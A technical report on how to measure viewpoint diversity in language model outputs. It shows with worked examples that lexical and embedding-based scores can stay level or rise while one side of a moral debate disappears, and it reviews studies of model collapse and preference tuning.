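# Measuring Viewpoint Diversity in Language Model Outputs

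## What viewpoint diversity is

Viewpoint diversity is how many viewpoints a set of texts expresses and how evenly the texts are spread across them. In this report, the texts are language model outputs. The common measures of variety in these outputs count words or compare meanings, and neither kind directly shows whether the answers to a moral question all take the same side.

Suppose that a model receives the question "Should the law let doctors help terminally ill patients to die?" six times and returns these answers:

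| Answer | Stance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. Dying people have a right to decide when their suffering ends. | for | the right to choose |
| Of course. The terminally ill ought to choose the moment of their own death. | for | the right to choose |
| Yes. Some hospice patients already stop eating to hasten the end, and a law would give them a gentler way to make that choice. | for | the right to choose |
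| Yes. No drug can reach some kinds of pain, and it is cruel to prolong them. | for | relief of suffering |
| No. Dying people have no right to decide when their suffering ends. | against | no such right exists |
| No. Sick people who feel like a burden would come under pressure to agree. | against | protection of the weak |

The two answers at the top make the same point but share only the words "to" and "their". Lexical diversity is the variety of words and word sequences in a set of texts, so rewording alone can raise it. Semantic diversity is the variety of meanings. Researchers usually estimate it with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model produces, one for each text. Texts that the model treats as similar get lists that are close together, and the score is the average distance between lists. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026)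 measures lexical diversity by distinct word sequences and semantic diversity by average embedding distance.

Answers that differ in meaning don't always differ in stance. The hospice answer would probably raise a semantic score because it adds a new setting and new facts, but it takes the same side for the same reason as the answers above it. The first "No" repeats the opening answer with two words changed, which reverses the verdict. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) makes the related point that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially one thing.

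### Stance and viewpoint

A stance is the side a text takes on a stated claim: for, against, mixed or none. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) drew on 227 papers to distinguish stance from concepts that researchers tend to confuse with it. An ideology is a stable system of beliefs that a group holds across many topics, whereas a stance concerns one target, such as a person, policy, event or claim. Sentiment is emotional tone, which can be negative even when the stance is favourable. One of their examples, from a debate on gun control, is "A firearm ban will only cause deaths of innocent citizens." The sentence is negative and fearful, but its author is in favour of gun ownership. Scoring sentiment is therefore a poor substitute for labelling stance.

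Many papers use the word "perspective" instead, which has no such fixed meaning. Daffara and colleagues found it in the titles or abstracts of 17 computational linguistics papers from 2015 and 624 from 2025. They treat it as an umbrella term for fifteen concepts, ranging from values to single claims.

A viewpoint is a stance together with the reasons or values that the text gives for it. This definition follows *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions* (Draws, Inel and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a label with two parts. The first part places the stance on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The second part, borrowed from communication science, is the "logic of evaluation", or the kind of good the text appeals to: what is inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional or ecological. For example, "Women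 should be treated fairly" and "empowering women would benefit the economy" both support feminism, but the first appeals to fairness and the second to economic benefit.

Draws and colleagues had crowd workers apply the label to 169 tweets, with acceptable reliability. In an exploratory study, they then found that readers judged sets of tweets that varied on both parts of the label to be more diverse than sets that varied only between for and against, as long as the sets did not contain too many extreme viewpoints. This is modest evidence that readers notice reasons as well as sides. However, annotators agree less when labels are more detailed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, earlier studies cited by Draws and colleagues reached 0.81 for two-way stance labels and 0.60 for three-way ones. Two trained annotators who looked for predefined frames in political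 news reached between 0.21 and 0.58, with the lowest agreement on the morality frame.

### Elements and categories

Before scoring the six answers or calling them diverse, we have to specify what we are counting. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) starts from Stirling's 2007 framework, in which diversity is a property of a system whose elements fall into categories. In ecology, the elements are usually individual specimens and the categories are species. For text, no choice is as obvious. If the elements are words and the categories are distinct words, almost any paraphrase adds to the score. If the elements are answers, the table above has two categories by stance, four by viewpoint, and six if each answer is its own category.

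Much of the literature does not define viewpoint diversity. Estève and colleagues examined 308 papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Only 188 measured diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Estève and colleagues compare this with ecology in 1971, when Hurlbert complained that so many incompatible definitions had made species diversity a "nonconcept".

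Researchers often compare texts directly instead of sorting them into categories, which matters especially for viewpoints. Each text is then both an element and its own category, so the number of categories equals the number of texts. Researchers can measure the distance between texts, but not how evenly the texts fall into categories, because every category holds exactly one. Estève and colleagues interpret the semantic measure in a well-known study of recursive training, by Guo and others, this way.

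It also matters which answers go into the set. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, took 500 prompts and drew 16 outputs for each. For any diversity score D, they defined per-input diversity as the average of the scores of the separate sets:

PerInputDiversity = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ)

Here Oᵢ is the set of outputs for prompt i and N is the number of prompts. For cross-input diversity, they took one output from each prompt and scored those 500 texts as a single set. The two kinds of diversity can change separately. In their experiments, training on human preference ratings reduced per-input diversity substantially and cross-input diversity less.

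For moral questions, per-input diversity has to come first, because a stance is always on a particular claim. A model might support assisted dying every time it is asked and oppose the death penalty every time. Pooled over both questions, its answers would be half "for" and half "against", which looks balanced, but a person who asked either question would never see the opposing view.

### Number, evenness and distance

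Once the categories are fixed, diversity has three components, which Stirling calls variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is the evenness of the spread over them, and disparity is the distance between them. Estève and colleagues illustrate each with animals. A community of 20 species is more diverse than one of 10. Three species with 100 specimens each are more diverse than three with 150, 100 and 50. Five bird species and five insect species are more diverse than ten insect species.

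The same is true of stances. If 100 answers to one question divide into 98 for, 1 against and 1 mixed, there are three stances, just as there would be with a split of 34, 33 and 33. Ecologists express the difference with Hill numbers, which give the number of equally common categories that would be just as diverse. In the version based on Shannon entropy, the even split scores 3.0 and the lopsided one about 1.1. A drift towards one side therefore changes evenness well before any stance disappears. Yet language researchers measure evenness least often. Estève and colleagues found simple counts of categories in 78 papers, averaged distances in 52, and pure measures of evenness in 3. They found entropy, which reflects both number and evenness, or one of its close relatives in 21.

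The distance between two positions depends on how they are recorded. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) compares two methods. The simpler one gives each position a whole number from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for) and subtracts. The other breaks the issue into five concepts, marks each position as against, neutral or for on each concept, and counts the changes that separate two positions. Five concepts with three marks allow 3⁵ = 243 positions, of which 35 occurred in the paper's corpus. Two people who both score 4 are at distance zero on the simple scale, even if they disagree about several of the concepts. For example, a measure based only on the scale would treat support for assisted dying on grounds of choice and support on grounds of pain as one position.

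### Three forms of pluralism

These components describe a set of answers but don't determine how much the answers should vary. Answers to a factual question should vary very little. Estève and colleagues, following the philosopher Sarkar, argue that the reason for wanting diversity should determine the measure. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three targets for questions on which people reasonably disagree.

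A model meets the standard of Overton pluralism when its response contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. On assisted dying, for example, the model would present the arguments about choice, pain and pressure on the sick in a single reply. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance, in which a fringe position appears equal to a well-supported one.

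A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a given standpoint, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. For example, if asked for a utilitarian's view of assisted dying, it should give an answer that follows from utilitarianism. It is hard to decide which standpoints to allow, and hard to avoid caricature, because a broad label hides differences among the people it covers.

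Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer to a question as often as people in a reference population do. If 60% of them support assisted dying, about 60 of 100 separate answers from the model should support it too. This requires choosing a population, and it is unclear which one is right for a general-purpose chatbot. The model would also express harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them, unless something else filters them out.

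A model can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. If it answers every request with the same careful survey of the arguments, it does well on Overton pluralism, but its stance distribution (the share of answers that take each stance) is 100% mixed, which fails to match a population in which most people have made up their minds. Another model might match the population to the percentage point but never show any reader more than one side. The results can differ because the standards measure variety among different elements, which are the claims within one answer for Overton pluralism and whole answers for distributional pluralism.

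### Training on a model's own outputs

A model could lose viewpoints by learning from text that other models wrote. Generation 0 writes a body of text, generation 1 trains on that text and writes its own, and so on. Some of this happens by accident, because model-written text spreads over the web, and some by design, because the supply of good human writing has not kept up with demand. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for the degenerative process that can follow. In early collapse, the model begins to lose the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variety. The main cause is sampling error. When a model writes M samples, anything with a probability below 1/M is expected to appear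 less than once, so it may well be missing from the next training set.

Sampling can also miss rare moral positions. If 1% of a model's answers defend an unusual view, a sample of 100 answers will not include that view about 37% of the time. Shumailov and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which each model trains only on a sample of the previous model's outputs and reproduces that sample perfectly. Eventually only one answer remains, and each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A stance with 5% of the answers therefore has a 95% chance of eventually disappearing. They add that low-probability events often matter to marginalized groups. However, their language experiment used a small model and Wikipedia text, and it measured how well later generations predicted text. It did not measure stances, so the loss of moral positions is an inference from the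 sampling argument.

Collapse can also be avoided. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that, in a simple bell-curve model, variety shrinks towards zero if every generation trains on a sample of the same size. It also shows, for a broader class of estimation problems, that the error stays under control if the samples grow fast enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data traces back only to stable sources.

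Researchers do not agree on what "model collapse" covers. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that two researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether collapse occurred. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also finds no general definition. It distinguishes knowledge collapse, a continuous narrowing of ideas, which is closer to a loss of viewpoints than a drop in performance is. A model could get worse at predicting text without its distribution of stances changing, or lose one side of an argument and still write as fluently as before.

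## What the usual diversity metrics compute and what collapse studies found with them

Much of the evidence on variety in model outputs comes from four scores. Distinct-n and self-BLEU compare wording, while mean pairwise cosine distance and the Vendi score usually compare embeddings. Three very short answers to the question about assisted dying are enough to show how each one works:

1. Yes, patients should decide.
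2. Yes, patients should choose.
3. No, doctors should refuse.

### Scores that compare wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the proportion of n-grams in a set of texts that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The three answers contain 12 words, of which 8 are different, so distinct-1 is 8/12, or 0.67. They contain 9 word pairs, of which 7 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.78. A score of 1 would mean nothing repeats.

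The metric comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which dealt with chatbots that gave the same dull reply to almost anything. Four stock replies, including "I don't know", made up 32% of the responses that a standard model of the time gave to lines of film dialogue. The paper divided the number of different pairs by the number of words, which would give 7/12, or 0.58, for the three answers above. Later papers usually divide by the number of pairs, so their scores are not comparable with the original scores.

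Text length also affects distinct-n. Common words recur more often in longer texts, so the score falls even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same. Some researchers cut all texts to the same length before counting. Others use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which compares the number of different n-grams with the number expected from random drawing in a text of the same length.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed self-BLEU to detect text generators that produce a small family of very similar sentences. BLEU is an older score from machine translation. It measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts, and it combines the results for several values of n. For self-BLEU, the references are the model's own other outputs. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) gives the formula:

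Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, S \ {sᵢ})

Here S is the set of N texts, and S \ {sᵢ} is that set without text i. In the example, 3 of the 4 words in the first answer and 2 of its 3 word pairs also occur in the other answers. BLEU multiplies these two fractions and takes the square root, which gives 0.71. The second answer gets the same score. The third shares only the word "should" and no word pairs, so it scores 0. Self-BLEU is the average, 0.47. Because a high self-BLEU means a repetitive set, many papers report 1 minus the score, which is 0.53 here.

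Self-BLEU depends heavily on the maximum n-gram length. For one model, Zhu and colleagues reported a score of 0.92 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.41 with n-grams of up to five.

Syntactic metrics apply the same idea to grammar, typically by averaging the distances between diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another.

### Scores that compare embeddings

Mean pairwise cosine distance compares every text with every other text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the score is the average over all pairs:

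D = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), over all pairs i < j

Suppose an embedding model gives the two "yes" answers a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the "no" answer. The three distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the mean is 0.37. Some papers halve the distances to keep the score between 0 and 1, which would make the score here 0.18.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that reads as a count of texts. It starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every text to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by the number of texts, n, and finding its eigenvalues gives n numbers that add up to 1. If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If no two texts have anything in common, each eigenvalue is 1/n. The Vendi score is then

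VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. This is the Hill number based on Shannon entropy, with eigenvalues in place of the shares of each category. For the three answers, the eigenvalues are 0.763, 0.204 and 0.033, and the score is 1.9. The set is about as diverse as two texts with nothing in common.

Both scores measure embedding spread, but Friedman and Dieng point out that mean distance becomes less sensitive as the number of distinct groups rises. A small change in mean distance can therefore accompany a large change in the number of distinct kinds of text. In a large sample split equally between two unrelated kinds of text, the mean distance is about 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. With four kinds the scores are 0.75 and 4, and with eight they are 0.875 and 8. The pattern is similar in real text. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 lines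 of news and 1,000 lines from a mixture of news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube. From news to the mixture, the mean distance rose from 0.81 to 0.95, while the Vendi score more than doubled, from 90 to 203.

Neither formula specifies what should count as similar. If two answers had a similarity of 1 whenever they took the same stance and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score would be the Hill number of the stance distribution. In practice, researchers usually measure similarity with an embedding model, and different embedding models can give very different results. Su and colleagues compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the mean distances were almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With an embedding model for writing style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models.

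### Guo and colleagues on recursive training

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of these metrics in collapse research, in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They started with OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of one task) on human-written text. This model, generation 0, wrote a new text for every example in the training set, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on those texts alone. They repeated the process until they had six models, generations 0 to 5. Each model started from the same base, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

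They ran the whole chain on three tasks, each giving the model more freedom than the last. The first was summarising news articles, with 306,522 training examples. The second was completing a computational linguistics abstract from its title and first sentence, with 40,512 examples. The third was writing a story from a short prompt, with 272,600 examples from a Reddit forum.

The scores below are percentages, and higher values mean more variety. The semantic score is the halved mean cosine distance between sentences.

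| Texts | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | 1 − self-BLEU | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, human | 7.36 | 48.1 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| News, generation 0 | 5.99 | 37.9 | 68.5 | 74.6 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| News, generation 5 | 3.66 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 65.3 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts, human | 3.09 | 35.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| Abstracts, generation 0 | 2.06 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 64.2 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
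| Abstracts, generation 5 | 1.69 | 13.3 | 29.5 | 57.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories, human | 2.23 | 30.5 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| Stories, generation 0 | 0.84 | 13.8 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Stories, generation 5 | 0.61 | 11.4 | 38.6 | 60.3 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Every lexical score fell between generation 0 and generation 5. Distinct-3 dropped by 28% for news, 39% for abstracts and 13% for stories. Syntactic diversity roughly halved for news and stories but rose slightly for abstracts. Semantic diversity changed little, falling by 1% for news and 6% for abstracts and rising by 3% for stories. Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic training data affects the form of texts more than their content. They considered the main problem with meaning to be that sentences stopped fitting together.

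They also conclude that diversity declines fastest in the most creative task, story writing. Their figures support this for grammar, but only by a small margin. All four lexical scores fell more slowly across generations for the stories than for the news summaries, the least creative task. Most of the stories' loss of vocabulary came earlier, between the human writers and generation 0.

Guo and colleagues also tested two more realistic versions of the story task. When they discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that a classifier rated least grammatical, lexical and syntactic diversity fell faster, probably because such filters tend to keep common phrasing. When they mixed a new 10% of the human stories into the training data each round, the decline slowed only a little. Shumailov and colleagues had found that keeping 10% of the original data almost preserved a model's ability to predict text.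 An amount of human data that preserves performance may therefore be too small to preserve variety, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

None of the six scores Guo and colleagues used identifies the position a text takes, and the tasks gave the models little occasion to take one. A summary should report the article's view, and an abstract describes research. Stories can carry moral views, but the study did not label them. The steady semantic scores are therefore not evidence that a range of viewpoints survived.

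### Later collapse studies

Some later work tracks properties closer to viewpoints. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) says earlier collapse research relied mainly on distributional and language-modelling metrics. It instead examines whether repeated training on synthetic biographies strengthens or weakens a model's social biases. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether traits from a broader set grow stronger when models of up to 70 billion parameters train repeatedly on model outputs. Its main result is that the process is mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it has little further effect.

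A stance distribution is different from a bias or a trait. A model could lose a stereotype about nurses, for example, and still defend assisted dying every time it is asked. To find out whether one side of a debate disappears, researchers need to ask each model generation the same contested questions and record the share of answers on each side.

### Diversity after preference tuning

Researchers also widely use these metrics to study what happens when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, commonly done with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. Like recursive training, these stages can narrow what a model writes.

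Kirk and colleagues found the drop in per-input diversity in 7-billion-parameter models that summarised Reddit posts. RLHF lowered both lexical diversity (EAD) and semantic diversity (mean cosine distance) compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Per-input diversity fell further when they strengthened RLHF's penalty for moving away from the earlier model, even though a stronger penalty should have preserved variety.

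Their third metric, NLI diversity, showed no meaningful difference between the models. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of texts scores higher if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. Of the study's metrics, it comes closest to measuring disagreement. However, there is little to disagree about when summarizing a single post, so the result is weak evidence about moral questions.

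The pattern also depends on the task. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in early tests on general instructions, and suspected that their metrics were unsuited to long answers. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) got different results for preference tuning in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, and attributed this to the choice of tasks.

A low score can also be an improvement if the lost variety consisted of bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested this with 108 open-ended programming tasks and 32 programs per task. Code suits the purpose because a computer can run it. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned a result, and treated two valid programs as equivalent if they returned the same results on every input. In its simplest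 form, their "effective semantic diversity" is

number of different valid behaviours / number of programs generated

If one of four programs crashes, two behave identically and one behaves differently, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. In a second experiment, on 100 creative writing prompts, another language model rated the stories' quality and their similarity to one another.

The table compares preference-tuned models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The figures are effect sizes, or differences measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

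| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Semantic diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

After preference tuning, lexical diversity fell for programs and rose for stories, while effective semantic diversity rose for both. Semantic diversity fell in both cases if the calculation ignored quality. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models also produced more duplicates. Their effective semantic diversity was still higher because many more of their programs worked.

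This argument is harder to apply to moral questions because someone has to judge whether an answer is acceptable, whereas a program either runs or crashes. If the judge gives low marks to answers that defend an unpopular view, a model that stops producing them could score higher on quality without appearing to lose any effective diversity.

Lexical and semantic scores diverge even more clearly in more recent results. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training, sampling 16 answers per prompt. Over 15 tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the raw model to 0.12 in the version trained to reason step by step and 0.11 in the version trained to answer directly. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while lexical diversity stayed level or rose. On story prompts, the reasoning model's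 EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so its stories used more varied wording but were more alike in meaning.

Guo and colleagues found the reverse in 2023, when wording became less varied but embedding distance held steady. The results may differ partly because the Olmo experiment compared answers to the same prompt, whereas Guo and colleagues drew sentences at random from outputs to many prompts. Even so, wording scores and embedding scores can't substitute for each other.

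The Olmo experiment also included PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested topics. Embedding distance on PRISM fell by 78% in the reasoning model, yet by the NLI metric its answers still contradicted each other more often than they implied each other. The researchers could not tell whether these answers took different stances or the model was incoherent. In the direct-answer model, implications came to outnumber contradictions, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of variety in stance as well as form.

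### What the scores are good for

Distinct-n and self-BLEU take little compute and detect repetition well. In the 2023 experiment by Guo and colleagues, later generations filled their abstracts with links to code and leaderboards, because real abstracts often contain one such link. N-gram counts are well suited to catching this kind of repetition. Distinct-1 also directly measures vocabulary loss when the texts are the same length. In the stories from that experiment, rare words became scarcer with every generation.

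Embedding spread is more useful for finding answers that repeat the same content in new words. On a set of school math problems, the 16 answers from the Olmo reasoning model had a Vendi score of 1.3. Majority voting among them improved accuracy by 0.4%, compared with 24% for the raw model, whose answers differed more. The reasoning model was already right far more often, but the low score correctly indicated that extra samples would add little.

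The Vendi score can also give more or less weight to rare texts. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores with a setting called the order, which is 1 in the original version. For a set with 90 copies of one text and 10 copies of an unrelated one, the score is 1.9 at order 0.1, 1.4 at order 1 and 1.1 at infinite order. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order is therefore better for detecting the loss of uncommon answers, provided that the embedding model places those answers away from the common ones.

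## Why these metrics can stay level while moral stances disappear

A model's answers to a moral question can lose one side of the argument while their diversity scores stay the same or rise. When the scores are based on word counts, this can happen with only four short answers.

### Word counts

Suppose that two generations of a model each answer the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" four times. The earlier generation produces set A and the later one produces set B:

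| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Eating meat is wrong. | Eating meat is wrong. |
| Killing animals is wrong. | Killing animals is cruel. |
| Eating meat is fine. | Animals deserve our protection. |
| Killing animals is fine. | Slaughter causes needless pain. |

Set A divides evenly between answers that condemn meat-eating and answers that defend it, while every answer in set B condemns it. The Shannon entropy of the stance distribution puts a number on the difference:

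H = −Σ qₛ log₂ qₛ

Here qₛ is the share of answers that take stance s. The entropy is 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two stances and 0 if they all take the same one.

Each set contains 12 word pairs. In set A, six pairs, including "eating meat" and "is wrong", occur twice each, so distinct-2 is 6/12. No pair occurs twice in set B, so its score is 12/12. The other lexical scores move in the same direction:

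| Score | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 − self-BLEU, up to word pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Stance entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Set A is as repetitive as possible by self-BLEU, because every word and word pair in each answer also occurs in another answer. People who disagree about a claim often repeat its wording, which counts as repetition in lexical scores.

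The scores can also stay exactly the same. If "cruel" replaces "fine" in set A, all four answers condemn meat-eating, but the pattern of repeated words does not change. Distinct-n and self-BLEU depend only on that pattern, so neither changes.

### Embedding spread

Embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording, so the mean pairwise distance might be expected to fall when a stance disappears. How far it falls depends on two quantities. Let answers that take the same stance lie a distance w apart on average, and let answers that take opposite stances lie w + g apart. If a share p of the answers takes one stance and the rest take the other, two answers drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In a large set, the mean distance is therefore

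D = w + 2p(1 − p)g

The term 2p(1 − p) measures stance diversity, ranging from 0 for a single stance to 0.5 for an even split. Mean distance includes this term, but multiplied by g and added to w, which may be much larger.

Take the invented values w = 0.40 and g = 0.02. An even split scores 0.41 and a single stance scores 0.40, so losing an entire side of the debate lowers the score by only 0.01. Losing a minority that held 10% of the answers lowers it by 0.0036. Both falls are proportional to g:

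| g | Fall when an even split becomes one stance | Fall when a 10% minority disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.0036 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.054 |

A small rise in w can offset a fall of this size. If the surviving answers become slightly more varied in style or subject matter, and w rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the score stays the same despite the loss of a side. Changes this small are common. In the recursive training experiment by Guo and colleagues, the mean distance between story sentences rose by 0.022 (0.011 on their halved scale). Those sentences were pooled from many prompts, so they are only a rough guide to how much answers to one question might drift.

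The Vendi score has the same weakness. For 100 answers with exactly these distances between them, the score is 12.6 when the answers are split evenly between stances and 12.1 when they all take one stance. If w then rises to 0.41, the single-stance set scores 12.7, higher than the even split did.

The formula also assumes that both sides are equally varied. If the side that disappears was the more repetitive one, mean distance can rise without any change in the surviving answers. Suppose that answers against a claim are on average 0.36 apart, answers for it are 0.42 apart, and answers on opposite sides are 0.41 apart. With an even split, the mean distance is 0.40. If the answers against the claim disappear, it rises to 0.42.

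In real text, many things contribute to w. *NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization* (Ghafouri, 2024) compared arguments on controversial topics from ChatGPT with arguments from users of Kialo, a debate website. The human arguments had more varied embeddings in almost every field, but Ghafouri points out that this variance mixes differences in topic, vocabulary, tone and style. ChatGPT tended to reuse sentence patterns, such as opening with "some people argue that", while people wrote in more varied ways. A model that learned to vary its openings could therefore produce more varied embeddings without expressing any new viewpoint.

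### How close opposing answers lie

The value of g depends on the debate and the embedding model, but experiments on real arguments suggest that it is often small. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) tests whether common embedding models separate opposing opinions, and Ghafouri's thesis includes the full experiment. The arguments came from Kialo, where each reply supports or opposes the argument it answers. The researchers paired arguments with the claims they answered and with other replies to the same claim, then labelled each pair as agreeing or opposing. The test set had about 113,000 pairs from 493 debates.

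The cosine similarities of agreeing and opposing pairs had almost the same distribution when calculated with all-mpnet-base-v2, a small embedding model that social scientists often use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.004.

This figure allows only a rough estimate of g. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 0.004 would mean their averages differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.2, g would be about 0.018, close to the invented value of 0.02. NV-Embed-v1, a far larger model that led a major embedding leaderboard at the time, also separated the pairs poorly.

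The same weakness affects searches. The researchers searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for ones similar to "Abortion is healthcare", using party as a stand-in for stance. Of the 129 tweets above their similarity threshold, 31 came from Republicans. Four of the five top matches shown in the thesis reject the slogan, and two of them contain the words "abortion is NOT healthcare".

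Embedding models seem to make this mistake because they respond strongly to shared wording. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, using opinions that people had written in online deliberations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the vocabulary, and once keeping most of the vocabulary but reversing the opinion. An embedding model passed if it placed the original closer to the version with the same opinion. Random guessing would pass half the time.

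| Embedding model | Correct on 875 rewritten sets | Correct on real opinions |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 60.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% | 59.2% |

The right-hand column comes from 11 sets of real deliberation data. For these, a model passed if it placed a participant's own text closer to a statement the participant had rated higher than to one they had rated lower.

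In one rewritten set, the original text argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Sentence-T5-XL gave it a similarity of 0.87 with the reversed version and 0.82 with the reworded one. The distances are therefore 0.13 and 0.18, so g is −0.05 for these three texts. If a model's answers followed this pattern, losing one side would raise the mean distance.

Blair and colleagues explain the results by dividing similarity into two parts, one from stance and values and the other from everything else, including style and wording. Cosine similarity adds the parts with equal weight. In ordinary debate the two parts tend to match, because people on the same side often use the same words. When the researchers made them conflict, the score usually tracked wording rather than stance. A language model that argues both sides in the same style might produce more of these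 conflicts than human debaters do, but the experiment did not test this.

Larger and newer embedding models also have trouble telling opposing stances apart. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three embedding models queries that named both a claim and a side, such as a request for arguments that support the claim. They checked which arguments each model placed closest to the query. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. If supporting and attacking arguments were equally common, a search that ignored stance would return the wrong side about half the time.

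Sparacino and colleagues also found that deleting words such as "supporting" and "attacking" from the queries changed the average similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036. A model that reads the query and argument together, which takes more compute, reduced the error rate only from 39.7% to 38.5%. These results show that a strong embedding model can match arguments to a query's topic while largely ignoring which side they take. The figures are not estimates of g, because following an instruction to find one side is a different task from measuring the distance between two opinions.

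### A score that rose as opinions became fewer

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, where they trained models to consider a question from several roles, such as different nationalities or schools of moral philosophy. To compute their first diversity score, the Role Opinion Diversity Score, they split each output by role, embedded each part and averaged the cosine over all pairs. They abandoned the score because it was sensitive to wording and did not fully capture differences between the opinions. They published no figures for this failure, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

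Wang and colleagues' replacement metric averages eight measures of words and sentence structure, including distinct-n, word entropy and variation in sentence length. Its scores agreed closely with diversity ratings by three PhD-level readers. Because their questions were multiple choice, Wang and colleagues could also count opinions directly, as the number of different options that appeared in one output.

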